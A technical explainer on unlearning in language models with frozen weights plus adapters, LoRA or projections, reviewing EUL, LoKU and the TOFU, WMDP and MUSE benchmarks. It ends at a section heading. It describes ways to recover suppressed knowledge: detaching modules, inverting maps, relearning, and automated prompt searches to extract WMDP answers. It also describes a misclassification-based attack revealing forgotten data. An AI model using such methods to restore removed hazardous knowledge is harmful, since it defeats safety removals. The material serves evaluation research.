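# Unlearning with adapters and linear maps on a frozen model, and whether it can be reversed

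## Unlearning with a frozen model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. A patient may want her records removed from a diagnostic model, or a developer may want to remove a chatbot's knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which prompted much of the early research.

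Most unlearning methods change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a smaller group of methods, the developer freezes the weights, attaches a small component to the model and trains only that component, so that the combined system no longer shows the unwanted knowledge but otherwise works as before. An early example is EUL, a layer that Chen and Yang inserted into a language model in 2023. Such components take little compute to train and are unlikely to damage the rest of the model, but the original model remains intact, including the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

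Two datasets define the unlearning task. The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence should be removed. The *retain set* contains the rest of the training data, or a sample used in its place, on which the model's behaviour should not change. *Utility* is a general term for how well the model still does everything it was not meant to forget.

The natural standard of success is the *retrained model*: throw the forget set away and train again from the beginning on what is left. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, therefore state the standard in terms of probability distributions. Let D be the training data, D_f the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

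Dist( P(U(D_f, A(D))), P(A(D \ D_f)) ) = 0,

that is, if the models that unlearning can produce follow the same distribution as the models that retraining can produce. It is approximate if the distance is no more than some acceptable threshold. Most published methods come with no proof of either and rely on tests.

Researchers rarely have a retrained version of a large language model to compare with the unlearned one. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give two reasons: the training data are too large, and outside auditors often cannot access them. Researchers either build a small artificial case in which retraining takes little compute, or skip the comparison and check directly whether the model still answers questions about the forgotten material.

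### What it costs to change every weight

The simplest way to unlearn without retraining is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the text in front of it. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on the forget set instead. With weights θ, step size η and average forget-set loss L, each step is

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ).

The loss has no upper bound, so the formula doesn't define when the model has forgotten enough. A common fix, gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

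In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested both methods and two others on models that had learned facts about invented authors. All four made the models less useful. Some models produced gibberish on every test set after only two passes over the forget set, even when the method had access to retained data. When gradient difference removed 5% of the authors, answers about the other invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and answers about general world facts hardly at all. Maini and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the weights that store facts about one author also store facts about similar authors. *GROM* (2026) tested gradient ascent and gradient difference on a different benchmark, where they cut a score for retained knowledge to 0.00 and 0.13 respectively.

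Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler objective that pushes less hard as the probability of the forget text falls further below its original value. Using *MUSE*, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that NPO removed memorised text well but sharply reduced utility.

Training all of a model's weights also takes a lot of memory. The usual training routine keeps two running averages for every weight it changes, one of the gradient and one of its square. Training all 7 billion weights of a model therefore means storing 14 billion numbers in addition to the weights and gradients.

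Freezing the weights removes most of this expense, but it only partly protects utility. Although the original weights stay intact, users interact with the frozen model and the addition together, and a badly fitted addition can produce gibberish, just as gradient ascent can. Designers therefore still need a retain set or an equivalent.

### Where the added part goes

A current language model is a stack of transformer blocks. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Inside a block, the attention step lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The block adds the output of each step to its input, so each step adjusts the vector instead of replacing it. A token's *hidden representation* is the vector that one block passes to the next.

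An *adapter* is a small set of trainable parameters added to the frozen model. It can be an extra layer between two existing ones, which modifies the hidden representation and passes the result to the frozen layers above.

A *LoRA*, or low-rank adapter, sits alongside an existing weight matrix. If the frozen matrix W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W₀ + BA,

where B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The number r, the rank, is far smaller than either side of W₀. For an input x the layer returns W₀x + BAx, and training changes only B and A.

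*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives example values of 4,096 for the width and 8 for the rank. At that width, a square W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The memory for gradients and running averages shrinks accordingly. The reduction can be larger over a whole model, because the developer may leave many matrices without an adapter. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, gives a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3.

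BA has the same shape as W₀, so after training the holder can either keep the adapter as a separate plug-in or add it into W₀ and store only the sum. *DAgent* (2025), a paper on automated data analysis, describes both options in passing. The second option, called *merging*, avoids extra computation when the model runs and leaves no separate part to unplug.

The other kind of addition is a linear map: it multiplies the hidden representation h by a fixed matrix. The most important case is a *projection*, which deletes the component of a vector along a chosen direction and keeps the rest. For a direction u of length 1,

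Ph = h − (u·h)u.

Suppose h has two dimensions and the unwanted knowledge shows up along u = (0.6, 0.8). A token with h = (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along u. The projection subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along u is zero.

Now suppose that all the retained vectors are multiples of (4, −3). The component of (4, −3) along u is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the same is true of its multiples, so the projection leaves them all unchanged. Here u spans the *null space* of the retained vectors, meaning the directions in which they have no component. A map that acts only in the null space can shrink, stretch or delete components there without changing any retained vector. Real hidden representations have thousands of dimensions, and those of varied text have at least a small component in nearly all of them, so a method often has to use directions in which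 the retained data have only small components.

Surveys classify these methods differently. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues sort unlearning methods by where in the model the change happens. Their architecture modification class has a branch for extra learnable layers, which includes EUL, and a branch for linear transformations, which includes LEACE, a map that erases a concept from hidden representations. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also have an architecture-centred class and mention adapter layers when they introduce it, but they put EUL under hybrid methods and LoRA, together with projections on the weights, under methods that change parameters. Qiu and colleagues group EUL and LoRA together as new structure added after training. The disagreement about LoRA has some basis, since a LoRA adapter starts as an added part and becomes a change to the weights once it is merged.

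### Three ways back

Write F for the frozen model and f for the added module. Fitting f never alters F, so

(F with f) without f = F, exactly.

No experiment is needed to show that removing the module restores the model's old behaviour, however well the module suppressed the knowledge. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues raise this as an objection to EUL, since without the added layer the model again behaves as it used to on the data it was supposed to forget. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about added structure in general. Lizzo and Heck consider the reversibility of auxiliary modules partly a merit, and it clearly is one for some purposes, such as when a developer has removed too much and wants to undo the mistake. Overwriting the weights doesn't guarantee that the change can be undone, although a saved copy of the old weights would make it just as reversible.

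Removing the added part requires access to the system's components. The company that runs the model has this access, as does anyone who downloads the model and the adapter as separate files, but a person who only sends questions through a web interface does not.

A second kind of reversal leaves the part in place and inverts its effect. After merging, someone who has the merged matrix W′ and a copy of the adapter can compute W′ − BA to recover W₀. Someone with only W′ would have to estimate BA. If a linear map shrinks the component along u to a tenth, multiplying that component by ten undoes it. A projection can't be inverted, because different inputs can give the same output. In the example above, (2, 1) and (3.8, 3.4) both map to (0.8, −0.6), so the output alone isn't enough to identify the input. This protects only what comes after the projection. The frozen layers before it still compute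 (2, 1), and a person who can read those layers can get that vector without inverting anything.

*Relearning*, the remaining kind of reversal, is further training after unlearning that brings the forgotten knowledge back faster than learning it anew would. It works even when no part can be removed and no map can be inverted. The speed matters because any capable model can learn a set of facts if trained on them. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and the model had only lost access to it. Lizzo and Heck list robustness against deliberate relearning among the field's open problems.

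Unlearning can result in suppression or deletion, which look the same from outside. *Suppression* means the knowledge no longer appears in outputs, but someone can still recover it from the system. *Deletion* means nobody can recover it from anything the holder keeps, including backups. A company that merges a forgetting adapter into its chatbot but keeps the original weights on another disk has only suppressed the knowledge.

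### How researchers test for forgetting

For **TOFU**, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors are fictional, no model can have learned about them in its earlier training. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) notes that inventing the authors makes available a reference model that has learned about only the retained ones, which approximates the ideal outcome.

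*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with that reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrased right answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the author tends to give a low R. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the ratios from the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. Strictly, such a value means only that the test found no clear difference,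 and the test finds differences less easily with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set than with the 400 of the largest.

*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording with the right answer, and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on retained authors, real authors and world facts. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean so that a single very low score substantially lowers the result. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

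Forget quality depends only on the probabilities that the complete system assigns to answers, so it doesn't test the frozen model alone. A system could match the reference perfectly with its module attached, yet correctly answer questions about every invented author once somebody detached the module.

**WMDP and MMLU.** *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collects expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge related to the most dangerous facts but leave out those facts, since publishing them would help an attacker. Each question has four options, so an unlearning method should bring accuracy down to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A score far below that would be suspicious, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently.

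To check utility, the same researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Their method, which changes weights in three layers, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Unlearning can therefore change weights without badly damaging the model overall, although accuracy fell heavily on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten material.

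This test does not use a retrained model. The forget set consists of relevant papers and documents, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same setup.

A model may hold knowledge that its answers do not show, so Li and colleagues looked for it in two further ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right option from the hidden representations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger model, but had produced nothing useful after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. The search is weak evidence because it covered only one question from each of two fields. Neither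 check involved retraining the model or detaching a part from it.

**MUSE.** Lee and colleagues work with real text. One forget set consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, the other of the Harry Potter books, for which the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about the series. They set six criteria. Three serve the owner of the data:

- *VerbMem* gives the model the opening of a forgotten passage and measures how closely its continuation follows the original wording.
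- *KnowMem* asks questions about the content and compares the answers with the right ones. The same score on the retain set measures utility.
- *PrivLeak* measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data.

The other three matter to whoever runs the model. The model must remain useful, and the method must work for large forget sets and for successive unlearning requests.

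PrivLeak can detect forgetting that goes too far. Models usually have a lower loss on text from their training data than on text they have never seen, and an attacker can use the difference to tell the two apart. If unlearning raises the loss too little, the forget set still looks like training data. If it raises the loss far too much, the forget set stands out as text that someone has tampered with. The score is the attacker's success at telling forgotten texts from unseen ones minus the success against a retrained model, divided by the latter. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means too little unlearning, and a large positive one means too much. On the news articles, *GROM* reports −3.80 for its own method and values above 100 for NPO and gradient difference. Two years earlier, Lee and colleagues had tested eight methods. Most reduced both kinds of memorisation to some degree, but only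 one avoided severe privacy leakage.

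## EUL, an unlearning layer inserted in a language model

*Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (Chen and Yang, 2023) presents EUL (Efficient Unlearning for LLMs) as a way to handle deletion requests that arrive one after another. An existing option, SISA, splits the training data into isolated portions, trains a separate model on each and saves checkpoints during training. To delete an example, the developer retrains the affected model from the last checkpoint before that example. Chen and Yang wanted to avoid both the retraining and the stored copies, which take up a lot of space.

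They worked with T5, a family of language models that take one text as input and produce another. T5-base has 223 million parameters and T5-3b about 3 billion. They first fine-tuned each model on a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then tried to remove the effect of some of the fine-tuning examples.

### The layer and its losses

The unlearning layer comes after the feed-forward network in a transformer block, the same position that a later method, UUE, uses. Chen and Yang freeze everything else and train about 0.5% as many parameters as the model contains, or roughly 1.1 million for T5-base. They write the combined model as F(f(x)), where F is the frozen model and f is the added part, although f sits inside F.

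Most of EUL's training objective comes from SCRUB, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues developed mainly on image classifiers in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). SCRUB copies the model and trains the copy (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher) on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. All of the student's weights can change in SCRUB, whereas EUL's student is the frozen model with its new layers, and the teacher is the same model without them.

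The *KL divergence* measures the disagreement. If the frozen model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y) and the combined model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q gives a low probability to an answer that is likely under p. The first loss is

L_KL = α Σ_retain KL(p‖q) − Σ_forget KL(p‖q).

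Training lowers this number, so it makes the divergence small on retained examples and large on forgotten ones. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the frozen model gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.37 if the combined model gives it 50%, 1.76 at 10%, and 3.82 at 1%. On the forget set, a confident wrong answer therefore lowers the loss more than a guess does.

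The second loss, L_TASK, is the ordinary task loss on the retain set, which keeps the model good at judging reviews. The third, L_LM, concerns the text itself. T5 originally learned language by filling in masked words, and L_LM is the loss from that exercise on the forget set with its sign reversed. Lowering it makes the model worse at filling gaps in the forgotten text. Because the fine-tuned model has a different task, Chen and Yang put the instruction "Predict the masked word" at the start of the input. The whole objective is

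L_EUL = L_KL + λL_TASK + γL_LM,

with α = 0.8, λ = 1.0 and γ = 0.2. They chose these values by a search over five candidates between 0.1 and 1.0.

The forget-set part of L_KL and the whole of L_LM can fall without limit, so training has no natural stopping point, as with gradient ascent. Chen and Yang cap it at three or five epochs, an epoch being one pass over the data. Kurmanji and colleagues had found that the loss oscillated when the student had to move towards the teacher on some examples and away from it on others. Like SCRUB, EUL alternates between the two sets instead of optimising everything at once, with one epoch on the retain set followed by one on the forget set. SCRUB starts with the forget set and finishes with several extra epochs on retained data to repair any damage.

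This objective doesn't match the goal Chen and Yang set for it. They want the old and new outputs on the forget set to have zero mutual information, so that the new output reveals nothing about the old one. But a layer that always reversed the frozen model's prediction would produce a very large KL divergence, and anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the original prediction. Zero mutual information would require outputs closer to random guesses. A retrained model doesn't meet this goal either, since it still classifies most of the deleted reviews correctly, as the original did.

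### Fusing several requests

When unlearning requests arrive in sequence, Chen and Yang train a separate layer for each request and then combine the layers into one. A developer could also continue training the existing layer on each new forget set.

Let X_i be a matrix whose rows are the hidden representations that enter the layer when the model reads forget set i, and let W_i be the layer fitted to that request. Treating the layer as a single linear map, its output is X_iW_i. The fused layer W should give nearly the same output on each forget set, so they minimise

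Σ_i ‖X_iW − X_iW_i‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ_i X_iᵀX_i (W − W_i) = 0.

If G_i stands for X_iᵀX_i, the solution is

W = (Σ_i G_i)⁻¹ Σ_i G_iW_i.

This is an average of the separate layers, weighted by the matrices G_i, and it needs no further training. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) published the same formula a year earlier, in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, for merging whole fine-tuned models. They point out that it becomes a plain average when all the G_i are equal.

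In one dimension each layer is a single number and each G_i is a sum of squares. Suppose the first request has the weight 0.5 and a sum of squares of 4, and the second has the weight −1 and a sum of squares of 1. The fused weight is

(4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1)) / (4 + 1) = 0.2.

The fused weight is 0.2, which has the opposite sign from the −1 required for the second request. The squared error is 1 × (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44 for that request and 4 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.36 for the first. The fused layer might forget very little about a person with few records because someone else had many.

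*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) gives a version of the formula that divides each G_i by the number of examples used to compute it. If the first request had four examples and the second had one, the two would count equally and the fused weight would be −0.25. This gives the smaller request more influence, but the fused weight is still far from the one either request requires.

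Real layers have many dimensions, which reduces the conflict. If the hidden representations of two forget sets shared no directions, the fused layer could match each separate layer exactly on that layer's data. But reviews of different films share most of their vocabulary, so in practice their representations overlap considerably.

Chen and Yang's formula uses no retained data, so the fused layer could change the model's behaviour on the retain set even if each separate layer was harmless there. Jin and colleagues also found that the plain formula produced degenerate models for some architectures. They corrected this by shrinking the off-diagonal entries of each G_i, usually to 0.9 of their value but to 0.1 for a version of T5-base. Chen and Yang's formula has no such correction, so it could have the same problem.

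Fusion also requires the holder to keep G_i, a matrix computed from the forgotten data. Chen and Yang consider storing G_i instead of the text a privacy advantage. G_i reveals more when it is computed from less text. For a single token with the hidden representation (2, 1), G_i has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and anyone who sees them can work out that the vector was either (2, 1) or (−2, −1). With thousands of tokens, the matrix mixes all the vectors together, and they are much harder to separate. Jin and colleagues let organisations share such statistics on the condition that the statistics don't leak information about the dataset. A holder who claims to have deleted the data would need to show that any G_i it still stores meets the same condition.

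### Results on reviews and conversations

The first dataset, IMDB, has 20,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. Chen and Yang used software to find the names of films, actors and directors, chose some at random and put every review connected with those names in the forget set. They removed 0.5%, 1% or 10% of the training data (about 100, 200 or 2,000 reviews). In the test set they replaced all names with special tokens.

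They compared EUL with five other methods. Besides retraining and SISA, these were ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient reversal (a form of gradient difference) and MEND, a model editor that they gave the forgotten reviews with reversed labels. The results for T5-base and the smallest forget set, as Chen and Yang report them, are:

| Method | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Masked-word loss on forget set | Test accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Time (s) |
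|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 1.46 | 93.2 | 100 | – |
| EUL | 65.7 | 1.78 | 93.0 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Retraining | 92.5 | 1.52 | 92.8 | 100 | 6,685 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5 | 1.47 | 93.0 | 100 | 4,200 |
| SISA | 91.5 | 1.54 | 92.4 | 98.2 | 1,580 |
| Gradient reversal | 68.6 | 1.56 | 92.0 | 97.3 | 4,400 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 1.60 | 92.2 | 98.5 | 34 |

EUL loses only 0.2 points of test accuracy and no retain-set accuracy, whereas gradient reversal, which changes the whole model, loses more on both. With 10% of the data removed, EUL's accuracy is 92.2% on the test set and 99.0% on the retain set. Results are similar on T5-3b. For the smallest forget set, test accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.5%, and forget-set accuracy falls to 70.2%, compared with 94.8% after retraining.

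The second dataset, SAMSum, contains about 14,700 conversations with summaries. The forget set is all the conversations that involve certain speakers. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a model's summary shares with the reference summary. When T5-base unlearned 0.5% of the data with EUL, its ROUGE-1 score on the forgotten conversations fell from 70.2 to 38.4, while the retrained model scored 42.4. On the test set, both models scored 46.8, compared with 47.2 for the original. T5-3b scored 41.0 on the forgotten conversations after EUL and 50.4 after retraining.

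The time EUL saves over retraining varies a lot. On IMDB with T5-base, EUL took less than a fifth as long as retraining. On SAMSum, it took 61% as long with T5-base and 72% as long with T5-3b. Training so few parameters doesn't reduce the time proportionally, because each example still has to pass through the entire frozen model and the retain set is nearly as large as the original dataset.

To test fusion, Chen and Yang removed up to five forget sets from T5-base in sequence, each 1% of IMDB, and averaged over the possible orders. They give full numbers for one sequence of three. With a single layer that they kept training, test accuracy went from 93.0% after the first request to 92.1% and then 91.0%. With separate layers and fusion it went from 93.0% to 92.8% and 92.4%. Accuracy on the forgotten reviews ended at 64.2% with the single layer and 60.8% with fusion. (The caption labels these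 last figures as retained accuracy, but they match the forget-set results elsewhere in the paper.)

Fusion protected the rest of the model better than continued training did, even though the formula doesn't use retained data. It also lowered forget-set accuracy more, which is odd, because the formula only makes the fused layer approximate the separate ones. Perhaps layers trained to forget one set of film reviews also disrupt the model's judgement of others. The experiment doesn't show how much fusion dilutes a small request, because all the forget sets were the same size.

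### Forgetting more than a retrained model

Chen and Yang treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, and by that measure EUL beats retraining by almost 27 points. But the retrained model never used the deleted reviews and still classifies 92.5% of them correctly, almost the same as its 92.8% on the test set, because a model that has learned to recognise praise can usually classify a new review. The original model's 100% included a few points from memorisation, which unlearning should remove. EUL lowers accuracy to 65.7%, so it has also damaged the model's ability to classify these reviews.

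This overshoot can reveal which reviews someone asked to have removed. The EUL model gets 34.3% of the forgotten reviews wrong and 7.0% of the test reviews, so an error is about five times as likely on a forgotten review. An outsider who has a review and knows its correct label can treat an error on it as evidence that the review was in the forget set.

Kurmanji and colleagues had warned of this problem, arguing that the right amount of error depends on why the developer wants to forget. If the examples carry a harmful bias, the model should never reproduce their labels, so the highest possible error is best. For privacy, the error should match that of a retrained model, and they added a step called rewinding to achieve this. The developer saves a checkpoint after every epoch, measures the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, and returns to the checkpoint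 whose forget-set error is closest to that figure. EUL could use the same step with little extra storage, since each checkpoint would contain only the small added layers, but Chen and Yang report results without it.

Their experiment with wrong labels fits the distinction. They changed the labels of 10% of the IMDB training reviews, then applied unlearning to make T5-base forget those reviews. Before unlearning, the model predicted the wrong labels 91.2% of the time. Retraining reduced this to 12.6% and EUL to 5.0%, while test accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.5% with retraining and 93.0% with EUL. Here the developer wants the model to stop predicting the forgotten labels, and there is no apparent harm in EUL's model predicting them less often than the retrained one.

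Chen and Yang tested whether unlearning made the forgotten data identifiable. After removing 1% of each dataset from T5-base, they trained a classifier to tell forgotten from retained examples by their representations after the model's final layer. An accuracy of 0.5 would be chance. On IMDB, the classifier scored 0.542 before unlearning, 0.550 after retraining, 0.566 after EUL and 0.626 after gradient reversal. On SAMSum, its score rose from 0.510 to 0.530 with EUL. They conclude that the deleted data are hard to identify both before and after unlearning.

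The test is weak evidence. Before unlearning, both groups were training data chosen at random by name, so they hardly differed and the score had almost no room to improve. A score near 0.5 is also the wrong target after unlearning. A retrained model has seen the retain set but not the forget set, so a good classifier should find some difference between them. A privacy test should compare forgotten examples with unseen ones, as PrivLeak does. Chen and Yang also mention that their classifiers did not converge well, so a low score may reflect a weak classifier.

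The EUL paper's accuracy figures point to a better attack, which guesses that a review was forgotten whenever the model misclassifies it. Suppose the attack is run on equal numbers of retained and forgotten reviews with known labels. In the 1% setting, the EUL model gets every retained review right and 35.6% of the forgotten ones wrong, so the attack is correct 67.8% of the time. On the retrained model, it is correct only 54.2% of the time.

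### What the frozen model still knows

EUL freezes the pre-trained parameters, so it cannot make them forget anything, although Chen and Yang describe the language-model loss as a way "to forget in pre-trained parameters" and to prevent easy extraction of the forgotten information. Without the added layers, T5-base would return to its original masked-word loss of 1.46 on the forget set. With them, the loss rises modestly to 1.78, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% for the correct masked word, compared with 23% in the original model and 22% after retraining.

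Retraining in this experiment does not remove pre-trained knowledge either. It took less than two hours on eight processors, so it can only have repeated the fine-tuning on film reviews. Any information about an actor that T5 had learned from its original training text would remain in the retrained model. The experiments therefore concern only the influence of particular reviews, not everything the model has learned about a person.

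An ablation, in which Chen and Yang removed one loss at a time, shows what each loss contributes. They used T5-base and the 0.5% forget set:

- Without L_KL, forget-set accuracy was 90.8% instead of 65.7%, and test accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4%.
- Without L_TASK, test accuracy fell to 91.0% and retain-set accuracy to 97.4%.
- Without L_LM, forget-set accuracy was still low, at 69.0%, but the masked-word loss was only 1.50.

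The last result is the most informative, because the layer had learned to misjudge the forgotten reviews while the model could still fill in their missing words almost as well as before. Adding a loss for masked words fixed this, but it doesn't guarantee forgetting on questions in other formats. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes the same weakness in newer methods, where a model can stop answering certain forms of question but keep the underlying knowledge. Every method in that paper looked worse at forgetting on a broader test that includes indirect and reversed questions.

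A later comparison also suggests that the IMDB results may be less general than they looked. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) used EUL as a baseline on LLaMA2-7B, a larger model, with three successive requests to forget TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 85.0% to 84.1% after the first request, from 87.3% to 84.4% after the second and from 85.3% to 80.1% after the third. Utility barely changed. The baselines trained all 6.8 billion parameters, so the comparison tests EUL's objective but provides little evidence about the inserted layer. The results suggest that an objective that easily disrupts a choice among labels may have much less effect on facts that a model generates as free text.

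Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give a reason to expect forgetting to be easy in Chen and Yang's set-up. When researchers fine-tune a model on the data they will later remove, those data are the last thing it learns, and it may overfit to them. The original T5-base classified every training review correctly, which is consistent with overfitting. Knowledge that a model picked up at an unknown point in pre-training may be harder to suppress.

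The same survey raises two technical objections to EUL, besides the return of the old behaviour when somebody removes the layer. Each unlearning request needs its own layer, which might not scale. The survey also rates EUL's forgetting guarantee as "weak", meaning that it covers only the model's output scores and not its parameters. A weak guarantee could be enough when outsiders can see only the outputs. Chen and Yang don't prove that EUL meets even this standard, and rely on measurements instead.

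Fusion partly addresses the objection about scale. The model runs with one set of unlearning layers however many requests arrive, and the holder doesn't have to keep the earlier ones. The fused layer W and the running total of the G_i are enough to add another request, because multiplying them gives back the sum Σ G_iW_i. Each request still requires a new round of training, including passes over the retain set. Fusion doesn't address the other two objections, because the fused layer can be removed as easily as the layers that went into it, and the weights beneath it stay the same.

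Chen and Yang did not test what happens when someone removes the layer or trains the model further. The questions they leave for future work include whether a model could recall forgotten content and whether unlearning could make that content identifiable.

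## Low-rank adapters trained to forget

The EUL experiments removed film reviews and conversations that the model had learned during fine-tuning. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to remove text that models had memorised in pre-training, using LoRA adapters instead of inserted layers. Their method, LoKU (Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning), combines a new loss for the forget set with a new way of choosing the adapter's starting values.

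The experiments used three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each forget set contained 32 passages of 200 tokens from a collection of text that is easy to extract from language models. The retain set was Wikipedia text.

A run succeeded if, within 20 epochs, two measures both fell below their values on text the model had never seen. *Memorisation accuracy* is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is the actual next token. *Extraction likelihood* is measured by giving the model the beginning of a passage and counting how many ten-token sequences in its continuation also occur in the original. Unseen text sets a reasonable target because a model can predict many of its tokens from grammar alone. Before unlearning, the largest model predicted 93.4% of the tokens in the forget sets correctly.

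### Why a plain adapter forgot too little

Cha and colleagues began with an ordinary LoRA adapter and gradient difference, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. Some runs did not reach the forgetting target within 20 epochs, even at high ranks. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, rank-16 adapters took 19.3 epochs on average, compared with 12.8 when all the weights could change. More epochs or a higher learning rate produced enough forgetting, but the model lost much of its ability to reason and hold a conversation.

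Their explanation is that the low rank leaves the adapter too little freedom to change the model. The usual starting values add to the problem. LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix, the gradient is GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. The second is zero at the start, so the first step of plain gradient descent changes only B, and the weight matrix changes by

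−η GAᵀA.

The first step uses only the part of the gradient G that lies along the random rows of A. In a layer with 768 inputs and an adapter of rank 16, that part accounts on average for 16/768, or about 2%, of the gradient's squared length. Later steps also change A, so the adapter can gradually learn more useful directions.

The position of the adapters mattered too. LoRA is often attached only to the query and value matrices in the attention step. On the smallest model, adapters on those matrices alone did not meet the target within 20 epochs. Many more runs succeeded when Cha and colleagues adapted the feed-forward networks.

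### The inverted hinge loss

Gradient ascent also has faults that do not depend on the adapter. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p_t be the probability of the token that really comes next, and p_v that of another token v. Apart from the step size, ascent changes the scores by

- −(1 − p_t) for the right token
- +p_v for every other token.

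Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's score more as that token becomes less likely, so its largest changes come after the model has forgotten. It also raises the score of every other token in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in the sentence.

Cha and colleagues wanted a loss that lowers the right token and mainly raises one plausible replacement. They started from the hinge loss, which some classifiers use to push the right answer above its best rival by a fixed margin. For probabilities and a margin of 1, it would be

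max(0, 1 − (p_t − p*)),

where p* is the probability of the most likely wrong token. Swapping p_t and p* makes training push the rival above the right answer. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the expression never falls below zero and the maximum is unnecessary. What remains is the inverted hinge loss,

L_IHL = 1 + p_t − p*,

which always lies between 0 and 2.

To find its gradient, note that raising a token's score by a small amount raises that token's own probability p at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers another token's probability q at the rate pq. For the right token, the gradient is therefore p_t(1 − p_t) + p_t p*. Working out the other cases the same way and reversing the signs, because training moves against the gradient, gives these changes:

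- −p_t(1 − p_t + p*) for the right token
- +p*(1 + p_t − p*) for the most likely wrong token
- +p_v(p_t − p*) for any other token.

(The main text of the paper prints the last case with an extra −1, but the derivation in its appendix gives the form above.)

For an example vocabulary of three tokens, the table lists the changes in the scores of the right token, the most likely wrong token and the remaining token, in that order.

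| Probabilities | Gradient ascent | Inverted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.30, +0.20, +0.10 | −0.35, +0.30, +0.05 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | −0.90, +0.70, +0.20 | −0.16, +0.28, −0.12 |
| 0.01, 0.90, 0.09 | −0.99, +0.90, +0.09 | −0.02, +0.10, −0.08 |

While the model still prefers the correct token, the inverted hinge loss raises the most likely replacement six times as much as the remaining token, compared with twice as much under gradient ascent. Once the replacement overtakes the correct token, the changes shrink under the inverted hinge loss but keep growing under gradient ascent.

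Training with the new loss slows down, but the loss reaches its minimum only when the model is completely certain of the replacement. A model that had never seen the passage would usually be unsure which token comes next, so prolonged training can make the model too certain of the replacement.

### Starting values from Fisher information

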